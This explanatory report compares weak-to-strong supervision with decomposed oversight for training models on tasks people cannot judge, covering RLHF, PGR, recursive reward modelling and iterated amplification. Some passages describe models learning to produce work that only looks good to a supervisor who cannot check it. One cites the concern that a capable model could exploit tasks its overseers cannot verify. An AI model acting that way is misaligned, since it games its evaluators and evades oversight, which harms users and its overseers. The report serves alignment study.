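# Weak-to-strong supervision and decomposed oversight: two ways to train models on tasks people cannot judge

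## Training a model on work its supervisor cannot check

Weak-to-strong supervision and decomposed oversight are two families of methods for training an AI model on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge. Developers shape the behaviour of today's language models largely by asking people which outputs are good and training the models to produce more like them. This works only if the people are mostly right, which becomes harder to assume as models take on work that is longer and more technical than their supervisors could manage. Weak-to-strong supervision trains the model on the supervisor's flawed judgements and relies on the model to become more accurate than those judgements. Decomposed oversight helps the supervisor judge well by dividing the work of judging into pieces that a person can handle.

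### Training from human feedback

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled it up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to teach behaviour that a person can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a robot with a nonhuman body. The procedure repeats three steps.

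1. **Compare.** A person looks at two samples of the model's behaviour and picks the better one. In the 2017 experiments these were video clips of one or two seconds.
2. **Fit a reward model.** A second network learns to give each sample a score, r, so that the scores predict the person's choices: P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). Equal scores predict a coin toss, a lead of one point predicts that the person picks A 73% of the time, and a lead of two points predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.
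3. **Optimise.** The original model learns by trial and error to produce behaviour that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model scores the agent's behavior in place of a person, which makes the method practical. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of their time.

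In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Their 40 contractors first wrote example answers to give the model a reasonable starting point, then ranked the answers it produced. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

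### When the judge cannot tell good from bad

The reward model learns to predict what the judge will say, and this procedure doesn't test whether the judge is right. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, and random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons. But an error the judge makes every time looks the same in the data as a preference, so more comparisons don't remove it.

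*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check for safety or for fidelity to the user's intentions. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a real code change of that size. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, used a pre-release Anthropic model to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days, adding 1,009,272 lines. He read outputs along the way, but his confidence came mostly from an existing test suite with about a million checks and from further copies of the model, which he had instructed to look for faults. Every test passed on every platform before he merged the code, yet the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and now did not.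 One of them came from an instruction placed inside a debugging check. The old language ran the check in every version of the program, but the new language removed it from the version that users receive, even though the line looked nearly the same in both.

Suppose a contractor had to compare two such changes as training data. She can see whether the code runs, whether it is tidy and whether the explanation makes sense, but she will probably miss the deleted instruction. If the faulty version reads better, she prefers it, and the reward model learns to score readability. Optimisation then pushes the coding model towards code that looks good to someone who cannot check it. The reward model may predict her choices perfectly, so measuring its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

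Bun was also a favourable case, because the old program defined what the new one should do and the tests already existed. Most hard requests come with neither a definition of correct behaviour nor tests. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) reduces the general problem to yes-or-no classification without access to the correct answers. Its examples include whether a statement is true and whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions.

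The *supervisor* is the person or model that supplies the labels, and the *student* is the model that trains on them. *Ground truth* means the correct labels, whether or not anyone has them.

### Two responses

The first response leaves the supervisor weak and works on the student. A person labels whole code changes as acceptable or not, as well as she can, and a much more capable model trains on those labels. The model might simply learn to reproduce her judgements, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues hope it will do better, because a model that can write complicated code should already have some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The labels would then only have to point the model to that concept, which it could apply even where the supervisor got the answer wrong. Getting a model to use what it already knows on a given task is called *elicitation*, and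 a student that outperforms its supervisor in this way shows *weak-to-strong generalisation*. Burns and colleagues tested the idea at OpenAI with small models supervising larger ones. On a task without ground truth, however, nobody can check whether the student learned the concept or the supervisor's mistakes. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post from OpenAI's alignment team, calls this a "leap of faith on generalization".

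Decomposed oversight instead helps the supervisor, by splitting the work into parts that a person can judge with a model's help. To check a million lines of rewritten code, one person might decide whether a single function still does what the original did, while another checks a summary of how two components fit together. Their judgements then combine into a verdict on the whole. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) sets out the fullest version, recursive reward modelling, in which the helping models have themselves learned from human feedback on simpler evaluation tasks. In its example of training a model to write a fantasy novel, reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and the user judges the novel using this material. The parts must cover everything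 that matters, because if the user forgets to assess some aspect of the result, optimisation can push it in any direction.

### Whether evaluating is easier than producing

Leike and colleagues explicitly base their proposal on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Ordinary RLHF depends on the same assumption whenever it trains a model to do something its raters could not do themselves. Decomposed oversight depends on it repeatedly, since each assistant's output must also be judged.

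Some problems fit the assumption very well. In the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the task is to find a round trip that visits every town on a road map exactly once. Known methods can need exponential time in the worst case, but checking a proposed trip only requires going down the list of towns. Bug reports often fit the assumption too. One of Sumner's reviewing models found that the program would release a piece of memory while another component was still using it. Finding that fault among a million lines of code is hard, but an engineer who knows where to look can confirm it by reading a few of them.

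The assumption that checking is easier than producing is more doubtful for yes-or-no questions, as Leike and colleagues acknowledge. A bare "yes" contains almost nothing to evaluate, so checking it can mean solving the problem again. They propose asking for an explanation as well, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce. That helps when a short, checkable explanation exists. The answer "yes, there is a round trip" can be checked by looking at the trip itself, but mathematicians know of no general form of proof for "no, there is no round trip" that is both short and quick to check. "This code has no security hole" is much more like the second answer. The assumption is therefore more reliable when someone points out a flaw than when someone certifies that there are none, and the supervisor of a large code change usually needs the certification.

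Few measurements exist of the gap between what people can judge and what they can produce. According to a footnote in the OpenAI post, the general pool of workers who helped train Ouyang and colleagues' models could usefully judge models built with roughly 100 to 1,000 times more pretraining compute than a model that merely matched the answers they wrote themselves. The footnote gives no supporting data. Nearly 70% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues list were general writing, open questions or brainstorming, where a reader can usually see what is wrong with an answer. Leike claims that AI alignment research is also easier to judge than to produce, but he concedes in the same talk that what counts as good alignment research is a really difficult question. He may be right about both, but that difficulty makes his claim about judging hard to confirm.

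### Measuring success without the answers

Without correct labels, it is hard to tell whether a supervision method works, so researchers test methods on tasks for which they have the labels and hide them from the supervisor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) develops one such design, called *sandwiching*, in which the model knows more about the task than a group of non-experts but performs less reliably than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get trustworthy work from the model without any help from the experts, including their published writing. The experts check the work only after the non-experts believe they have succeeded and stop. The aim is to find a method that non-experts can get right on the first attempt, because in real use there will be no experts to check the result.

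Bowman and colleagues' own trial was simpler. Answer keys replaced the experts, and the participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. People working with the model did better than the people or the model did alone. Keeping the supervisors weak enough was also a problem. In each of two groups of five, one participant working unaided beat the model's best result. In one group that participant scored 84% on exam questions, against 57% for the other four, and in the other group 89% on a timed reading test, against 49%. The researchers left both participants out of the results. Leike raises the more lasting problem that at some point there will be no better-informed humans left to hire.

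Burns and colleagues put a small model in the non-expert's place. They train the small model on ground truth, have it label fresh examples, and train a strong model on those labels. They also train the strong model directly on ground truth, and its score then is the *strong ceiling*, their estimate of what the model can do when fully elicited. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, compares the three scores:

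PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. Scores of 78%, 79% and 80% also give a PGR of 0.5 (1/2).

A PGR means little without the three scores used to compute it. The first student gained ten points but still gets 30% of the answers wrong, while the second gained one point and gets 21% wrong. Even with a PGR of 0, a student in the second case would be 78% accurate, compared with 70% for the first student. Small gaps also make the ratio unstable. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a one-point gain may be chance, and the measured PGR could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

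The ratio also gives every mistake the same weight, so a misjudged comma counts as much as a missed security hole. Calculating PGR requires a ceiling, which researchers can measure only with ground truth. They can therefore calculate it in experiments where the correct answers are known, but not on the tasks for which they ultimately want the method.

### What "scalable oversight" refers to

Researchers use "scalable oversight" in two ways. Bowman and colleagues use it for the whole problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at a task, a definition that covers weak-to-strong methods. *Confirmation bias* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) both include weak-to-strong generalisation in their surveys of scalable oversight. Burns and colleagues reserve the phrase for techniques that improve human supervision, and contrast these with their own attempt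 to generalise beyond it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes the same distinction. Ansh does too in *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, calling the two approaches "orthogonal" and encouraging researchers to mix them freely. Hase's lecture slides, *Scalable Reward Learning*, avoid the conflict by using their own title to cover both approaches, which he describes as "improve our evaluation ability" and "just generalize correctly".

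The choice of definition makes little substantive difference, but a reader who misses it can mistake a finding about debate or critique for one about weak labels. This report uses *scalable oversight* in the narrower sense, to mean methods that make the supervisor stronger. These include decomposed oversight and debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge. Weak-to-strong supervision is a separate approach.

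## The case for learning from a weak supervisor

Weak-to-strong supervision relies on the strong model already having enough knowledge of the task for imperfect labels to draw it out. Burns and colleagues expect this knowledge to come from pretraining, because a model that learns to predict an enormous amount of text forms internal representations of many things a supervisor might ask about.

### Why flawed labels might be enough

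Suppose a small model labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and gets 25% of them wrong because it misses sarcasm. A much larger model then trains on those labels. If the larger model can already distinguish praise from complaint, it needs almost no further learning to match the 75% of labels that are correct. To match the rest, it would have to learn which sarcastic reviews the small model mislabels, which is a more complicated rule. If the larger model learns the simpler rule first and training stops soon enough, it ends up more accurate than the labels it trained on.

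Burns and colleagues call a concept *salient* when the model represents it in a way that training can easily pick up, though they list finding a good definition of salience as an open problem. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiments on openly available models, compares salience to a Bayesian prior. The supervisor's habits explain every label, including the wrong ones, so the labels are better evidence for those habits than for the truth. On this reading, the student gets the right answers because it starts out strongly inclined towards them. More labels strengthen the evidence for the habits, and Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited data, a student trained this way should copy its supervisor perfectly, for a PGR of 0.

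Some of their results support the premise that the strong model already has the knowledge. On many of the seven language tasks they compared, putting five solved examples in the largest models' prompts worked about as well as retraining them. They also fitted *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations without changing the model. With correct labels, a probe on the original model averaged 72% accuracy, and retraining the whole model averaged 82%. When they first trained the model on weak labels, a probe fitted with correct labels reached 78%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to find inside the model, although fitting the probe still required correct labels.

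Language models' pretraining text may have included these tasks, which would make the knowledge unusually easy to bring out. To avoid this problem, Burns and colleagues ran one experiment on images, using strong models pretrained on unlabeled pictures. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which named the object correctly 56.6% of the time. The better of the two strong models reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct labels. Training on the weak labels therefore closed about 40% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the strong model's accuracy with correct labels.

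The theory is less developed. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats it as an open question whether ordinary training can provably bring out the right features while preserving a model's other abilities. The paper studies this in two-layer networks, which are far simpler than language models.

### The design of the 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues used a series of models with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in their results is a small model from this series, not GPT-2 itself. None of the models had yet learned to follow instructions.

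For the language tasks, the researchers turned 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense, reading comprehension and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice science question became several items, each asking whether one of the proposed answers is correct. They balanced the items so that guessing would score 50%. They trained the small model on half of the items and had it label the other half for the student, keeping items about the same question or passage in the same half. Its labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the answer is correct. The researchers decided when to stop training the student by checking its agreement with further labels from the small model, without using the correct answers.

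Researchers who repeatedly check results against the correct answers can end up choosing methods that happen to suit the test. To limit this, Burns and colleagues kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of their experiments while developing their methods.

The chess task used puzzles from the website Lichess, with 50,000 to train the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for testing. The model had to produce the best first move. Here the weak label was only the move the supervisor rated most likely, so the student had no information about the supervisor's uncertainty.

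The third task was reward modelling, on the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each example contains a conversation and two possible replies, and the correct label is the reply that a human labeller preferred. The weak supervisor was a small reward model. It scored both replies and converted the difference into a probability, as reward models do in ordinary RLHF. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately the student predicted the human choices, but did not use it to train an assistant.

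### Half the gap on language tasks, a tenth on preferences

On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when it trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, even though nothing in the training encouraged it to disagree with those labels. Across the three settings, students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of model sizes tested.

EleutherAI's replication makes it unlikely that this was a quirk of OpenAI's models. The group used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a different developer's model, Llama 3, with 8 billion. The student beat the supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. On four others, every model was almost perfect.

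Results on chess puzzles were worse. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and some students solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without any puzzle training. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size, and passing labels up through models of intermediate size also helped.

Results were worse still for reward modelling, where PGR was roughly 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. This result matters most for the method's purpose, because developers would use a reward model to train an assistant. Leike, who worked on the experiments, said in his 2024 talk that he cared much more about reward modelling than about the language tasks. He took the result as some evidence that RLHF will not scale. If people become weak supervisors of much stronger models, and those models generalise as poorly as these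 did, training will leave much of the models' ability unused. He added that people are not yet weak supervisors in this sense, and that the argument is an analogy, since people differ from small models.

Burns and colleagues do not know why the results for reward modelling were so much worse than those for the language tasks. The elicitation argument suggests one possible reason. The difference between favourable and unfavourable reviews appears constantly in pretraining text. But which reply OpenAI's labellers would prefer depends on a particular mix of accuracy, tone, length and much else, and there is no reason to expect pretraining text to reflect that mix. If so, the model may have many relevant concepts but no single salient one for the weak labels to pick out.

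### A loss that lets the student disagree

Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from the supervisor's label, including when the label is wrong. Burns and colleagues added a second term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer. With slightly simplified symbols, their *auxiliary confidence loss* is:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", and w is the supervisor's. h is f rounded to 0 or 1, and α sets how much weight h gets. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty in classification: CE(f, q) = −q ln f − (1 − q) ln(1 − f). It is smallest when the prediction f equals the target q. The first term pulls the student towards the supervisor's label, and the second pulls it towards a more confident version of what it already predicts.

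Suppose the item asks whether carbon dioxide is the gas that plants take in for photosynthesis. The correct answer is yes, to which the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3 and the student 0.8. Under ordinary training the target is 0.3, the penalty is 1.19, and the student moves down towards the wrong answer. With α at 0.75, the highest value Burns and colleagues used for their largest students, the student's answer rounds to 1, and the two terms combine into a single target of 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The penalty falls to 0.47, and the student moves slightly upwards. With α at 0.5, the highest value for smaller students, the target is 0.65, so the student becomes less sure but still answers yes.

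In both cases the supervisor's label cannot overturn the student's answer on that example, however confident the supervisor is. But the calculation would be the same if the proposed gas were oxygen and the student were wrong, so the loss helps only if the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. Burns and colleagues increased α gradually from zero over the first 20% of training, which lets the student learn what the question is from the labels before its own answers count for much.

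A student that leans towards "yes" on everything could reinforce that tendency until it gave no other answer. To prevent this, they set the rounding threshold separately for each batch, rather than fixing it at 0.5, so that exactly half the examples rounded to 1. They chose half because half of the correct answers in their data were "yes". Adjusting the threshold made little difference in most cases but a large difference in a few. It requires knowing roughly how common each answer should be. It is also practical only when there are few possible answers, so the method as they built it does not carry over to open-ended writing.

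For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The starting figure is lower than the "about half" that Burns and colleagues call typical for a GPT-2-level supervisor, so the size of the improvement depends on the baseline. On many datasets the student came close to its strong ceiling.

The loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. It also helped little, or did some harm, when supervisor and student were close in ability, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. In EleutherAI's replication, it did better than ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which is weak evidence that it typically helps. The group estimates that its models fall in the size range where Burns and colleagues had also seen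 little effect, so the replication neither contradicts nor confirms the jump to 80%.

### Making preferences easier to learn

Burns and colleagues had a different remedy for reward modelling. If the problem is that the concept isn't salient to the model, further training on relevant text might make it so, even without labels. They cite earlier work in which a language model trained on unlabelled online reviews came to represent sentiment clearly.

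In *generative finetuning*, the strong model first trains to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the comparison data. This text includes both good and bad replies, without labels showing which ones people preferred. The model then trains on the weak supervisor's labels as before. Adding the first step raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers gave the strong ceiling the same extra training, which improved it too, so the comparison was fair.

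Even after this gain, most of the gap remained. Burns and colleagues raised PGR to 30–40% by also stopping training when the student scored highest against the correct answers, but they call this cheating because it can't be done on a task without ground truth. The method itself may also leak information, because some of the replies came from people or stronger models. The student may have learned what good answers look like from text its supervisor could never have produced.

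### Weak models that supply reasoning

In the 2023 experiments, the student received only a label for each example. Since then, much of the progress in language models has come from training them to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The usual method is reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, in which a model attempts problems and earns a reward when its final answer passes an automatic check. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, asked whether a small model trained this way could pass the skill on to a larger one that had not been.

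Their weak teachers wrote full solutions to competition mathematics problems, and the stronger students trained to reproduce them. The researchers compared training on every solution, only those with correct final answers, and only those with wrong ones. They scored the students with a version of PGR in which the ceiling is the student's own score after reinforcement learning. The table gives results on the MATH benchmark for one student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 60.2% before any of this training and 80.2% after reinforcement learning.

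| Teacher | Teacher's score | Solutions used | Student's score afterwards | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 32.2% | all | 52.0% | 41% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 32.2% | correct only | 69.2% | 77% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0% | all | 71.2% | 58% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0% | correct only | 79.0% | 94% |

The 94% figure in Yuan and colleagues' abstract depends on an answer key for the student's training problems, which a supervisor lacks in the situation weak-to-strong supervision is meant for. Without the key, training with the same teacher recovered 58% of the gap. The measure can also be misleading. In the first row, the student lost eight points and still "recovered" 41% of the gap, because the calculation starts from the teacher's score and ignores what the student could do before training.

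More surprisingly, training the student only on the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's solutions with incorrect answers raised its score from 60.2% to 70.2%, almost as much as training on all of that teacher's solutions. The same teacher also produced a better student (71.2%) than a 32-billion-parameter teacher that had never learned to reason at length (67.2%). As the elicitation argument predicts, the students seem to have learned mainly how to lay out a long solution and to have supplied much of the mathematics themselves.

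Some of the improvement may be more superficial. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the same student scored 14% at the start, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and 32% after training on all of the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's solutions. A model that scores below chance is probably failing to give its answers in the expected form, and learning that form would account for a good part of the gain.

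Because correct labels help so much, researchers have tried to predict which weak labels are correct. Burns and colleagues used the simplest filter, keeping only the labels about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a more elaborate filter, a network that predicts from the supervisor's internal activations whether a given label is right. On knowledge questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, students trained on the filtered labels matched students trained on correct labels, and sometimes did better. But such a network must learn from examples with known answers, so the method needs some problems that people can check and that resemble the ones they cannot.

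### Transferring the change instead of the model

Imitating a weak teacher becomes harmful once the student is clearly better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students. On the 2024 problems, the student, R1-Distill-7B, scored 56.7%, and its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 51.3%. Training the student to match the teacher's choices lowered its score to about 50%.

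Yet the teacher had learned a great deal. Before reinforcement learning it had scored only 28.5%. Feng and colleagues therefore transfer the difference between the two versions of the small model. For each word (strictly, each token) that might come next in a solution, they calculate:

r = log(probability after reinforcement learning) − log(probability before)

The score is positive for words that reinforcement learning made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. The student generates its own solutions. At each step, the two small models score the candidate words, and the student is trained to favour the higher-scoring ones. A penalty keeps the student from moving too far from its original behaviour.

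Suppose the small model checked its answer at the end of a calculation 20% of the time before reinforcement learning and 50% of the time after. Its odds of checking rose fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. A stronger student that makes fewer slips checks 10% of the time, or odds of 1:9. Imitating the small model would push the student to 50%. With the penalty at a standard strength, the new method instead applies the small model's fourfold increase to the student's own odds, raising them to 4:9, so the student checks about 31% of the time.

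There is a mathematical reason to treat r as a reward. Reinforcement learning of this kind usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. The best possible solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives:

log(after) − log(before) = reward/β − a constant for each question

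The difference between the two versions would therefore rank the answers to a question exactly as the reward did if training found the best solution. Real training only approximates that solution.

With this method, R1-Distill-7B rose from 56.7% to 63.1%, and Qwen3-4B, which was already far ahead of the teacher, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Both also improved on the 2025 problems. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so Qwen3-4B's gain is about one and a half more problems solved on average. The savings in computation are clearer. Reinforcement learning took 320 hours on 32 processors for the 7-billion-parameter model and 160 hours for the small model, and the transfer then took about 4 hours on 8 processors. For the same number of reinforcement-learning steps, training the small model and transferring the change gave a better large model than training the large one directly.

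The scores become unreliable when the student produces text that neither version of the small model would have produced. Feng and colleagues found that training on longer stretches of the student's text could make results worse, and that the right penalty strength varied between pairs of models.

Other groups published variations within months, and *Allspark* (2026) classes several of them as methods that transfer a change the weak model learned. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds the difference between the predictions of a better and a worse small model to the predictions of the student's base model, then trains the student to match the result. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), the student does its own reinforcement learning against an automatic checker, and the weak model's change strengthens only the updates that point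 the same way. The paper's tests cover mathematics, logic, code and the use of visual tools. The resulting students resemble models trained with the checker alone more than they resemble their weak teachers, which suggests that the weak model mostly speeds up learning that would have happened anyway.

### When the rewards themselves are unreliable

All these reasoning methods depend on correct answers at some point. The teachers used by Yuan and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues had learned from such answers, and the reverse-distillation method also needs a checker for the student's own work. The supervisor in the 2023 experiments had learned from correct labels too, but it stood in for a person who is partly right. The new methods mainly save developers computation. They are relevant to tasks people cannot judge only if a change learned on problems with known answers also helps on problems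 without them, and mathematics benchmarks cannot test that.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) comes closer to the original problem, because the training rewards in its experiments are themselves poor. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems under three kinds of weak supervision: very few training problems, rewards that were sometimes wrong, and substitute rewards that needed no correct answers. Qwen models generalised under all three in mathematics and science, which their pretraining had covered well. On graph problems they failed even when only a moderate share of the rewards was wrong, and Llama models failed in all three subjects.

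This result is good evidence for the elicitation argument, but it also limits the argument, since weak supervision worked where the model had the relevant knowledge and failed where it did not. It also limits what can be concluded from the other reasoning results. Yuan and colleagues trained only Qwen models, and the student models Feng and colleagues used were Qwen models or built on one. Both groups trained them on mathematics, where weak supervision had the best chance of working.

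## The case for breaking evaluation into parts people can judge

On a task without ground truth, a developer cannot tell whether a student model will learn well from poor rewards, as the Qwen models did on mathematics and the Llama models did not. Supporters of decomposed oversight do not want to rely on generalisation when nobody can check the result. They propose building a judge who can check it and training the model on that judge's verdicts.

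Leike describes the most extreme way to rely on generalisation as collecting a lot of human feedback and hoping for the best. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* warns that a model more capable than its supervisors would probably know which tasks they cannot check, and could most easily turn against them on those tasks. If so, its good behaviour on the tasks they can check would be weak evidence of how it behaves on the others.

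In an interview with Filan (2023), *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said ordinary human feedback will not scale because it assumes people understand in detail what the system is doing. He called scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge, a natural continuation of human feedback.

That help needs checking too. Leike addresses this with a recursive argument in his talk on scaling human feedback. If judging work is easier than producing it, then a helper that assists with the judging has an easier task than the model that did the work. Its output should therefore be easier to judge, especially with help from another helper whose task is easier still. After enough of these steps, a person should be able to judge the last helper's output alone.

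### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues turn this argument into a training procedure that starts from the bottom of the chain.

1. The user trains agent 1 by ordinary reward modelling, on a task whose results she can judge unaided.
2. Agent 1 helps her judge the work of agent 2. Her judgements train a new reward model, and agent 2 learns to score highly on it.
3. Agent 2 helps her judge agent 3, and so on. In general, agent k − 1 helps her evaluate agent k.

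The help can include summarising a large amount of data, solving a sub-problem the user has separated out, or interpreting what goes on inside agent k. Agent k − 1 helps assess agent k's work rather than doing that work, so it is not a weaker version of agent k, although the same network may serve as both.

Leike and colleagues leave most details of their novel-writing example open. The table shows one way to fill them in for two levels.

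| Model in training | What it produces | What the person judges | What learns from her choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, as summariser | A short summary of one chapter | Which of two summaries is more faithful, after reading the chapter | Reward model 1a, which scores summaries |
| Agent 1, as character tracker | An account of how a character changes over a few chapters | Which of two accounts fits those chapters better | Reward model 1b, which scores such accounts |
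| Agent 1, as copy-editor | A list of language errors in a passage | Which of two lists is more accurate | Reward model 1c, which scores error lists |
| Agent 2, the novelist | A complete novel | Which of two novels is better, using agent 1's reports and some sample pages | Reward model 2, which scores novels |

Breaking evaluation into parts could save people a lot of time. A novel of 100,000 words takes nearly seven hours to read at 250 words a minute, so 1,000 comparisons between two complete drafts would take more than 13,000 hours. Thirty chapter summaries of 150 words each take 18 minutes to read. If people read the summaries instead of the drafts, the same 1,000 comparisons would take 600 hours, plus the time spent on the other reports and the sample pages.

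But reward model 2 learns the user's opinion of novels as agent 1 summarises them. If agent 1 makes dull plots sound lively, the user will prefer novels with dull plots, and the agent writing the novels will learn to produce them.

Chapter summaries can also miss problems that span chapters, such as a character who dies in chapter 4 and speaks in chapter 20. Finding them requires an assistant that reports on the whole book. The user cannot quickly judge its reports by reading the book, so she needs the chapter summaries to judge them. The whole-book assistant becomes agent 2 and the novelist becomes agent 3.

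Leike and colleagues think it may be better to train the agents together than one after another, though sequential training is easier to describe. A summariser trained only on published novels might do badly on the strange drafts of a half-trained novel-writing agent. They compare the finished hierarchy to a company in which managers assess only their direct reports, while the user can give feedback at any level. As the chain grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the details to agents she has come to trust.

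### Splitting the task itself

Recursive reward modelling splits the evaluation of the novel into parts, but not the writing. The proposal was easy to misread. In the comments on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), the forum post that announced it, one reader thought it meant dividing a sum into smaller sums for different agents. Leike replied that this was a different method.

That method is close to *iterated amplification*, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed for tasks that no single person can perform or judge. They call the person H and the model X. H works with several copies of X, and X then learns to do alone what the team could do together. Four processes run in parallel:

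1. H receives a question, chooses a sub-question and passes it to a copy of X. After a fixed number of sub-questions, H writes a final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate H's sub-questions and final answers, which saves human time.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions in the same way.
4. X trains to give those final answers directly, without asking sub-questions. The improved X then answers the sub-questions in the other processes.

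One test problem shows how each round of the loop builds on the last. Each entry in a 64-entry table gives the entry to jump to next, and the question is where a chain of 32 jumps ends. H can look up two jumps unaided. Once X has learned to answer two-jump questions, H can answer a four-jump question by asking X twice, and X then learns to answer those. Three more rounds bring X to 32 jumps, although H never has to do more than divide a chain in half. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of H. The experiments used a short program in place of H, so they do not show whether people can split real tasks.

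X learns what counts as a good answer from the way H combines the parts, since the training has no outside definition of one. For example, when H compares two designs for a public transport system, copies of X might estimate the costs, forecast how many people will travel and look for risks. H then decides how much extra cost a more reliable service is worth, and X learns this value judgement along with the forecasting.

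To write a novel, iterated amplification would have H divide the work, perhaps into a plot outline, character sketches and scenes, and train X to produce what the team wrote. Recursive reward modelling lets the agent write in whatever way earns a high score. This gives the agent more room to find something no human-led team would have thought of, but also to find something that scores well without being good.

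Leike and colleagues expect training on expert reasoning to produce models that are easier to interpret and trust, but they suspect it may be less competitive. Christiano and colleagues grant that solving a problem in independent pieces can be much less efficient than solving it whole. They reply that the model X does not have to work in pieces, because it trains only on final answers and may reach them by another route. In the interview with Filan, Leike accepted that models trained on broken-down tasks might be less capable. He thought this mattered less for a system that does alignment research, because it only has to be useful to its developers and need not win customers.

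The two methods overlap. Leike and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation, and Christiano and colleagues expected many applications of their method to need a learned reward too. In the comments on Vika's post, Christiano later described iterated amplification as any training loop that alternates between making an agent more capable, usually by splitting tasks among its copies, and training a new agent on the result. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the version based on copying answers *imitative amplification* and pairs it with a safeguard in which the person, helped by the model, inspects the model as it changes during training.

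*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains a single model to split tasks, solve the pieces and evaluate the solutions, and finds that each skill needs its own training signal. The model writes its own marking criteria for the pieces, and training favours criteria that rank attempts as verified outcomes do. The original proposals were meant for tasks without such outcomes.

### The conditions on a split

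Each helper's task must be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate, or the chain never reaches work that a person can judge alone. Checking a novel's spelling is easier than writing the novel, but assessing whether its ending is earned may take as much literary judgement as the user needed to begin with. In that case, a helper would be no easier to check than the novelist. In a forum comment included in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, Leike conceded that philosophy may be such a case. He wrote that evaluation there is often much harder, and that he was not sure it is always easier than generation.

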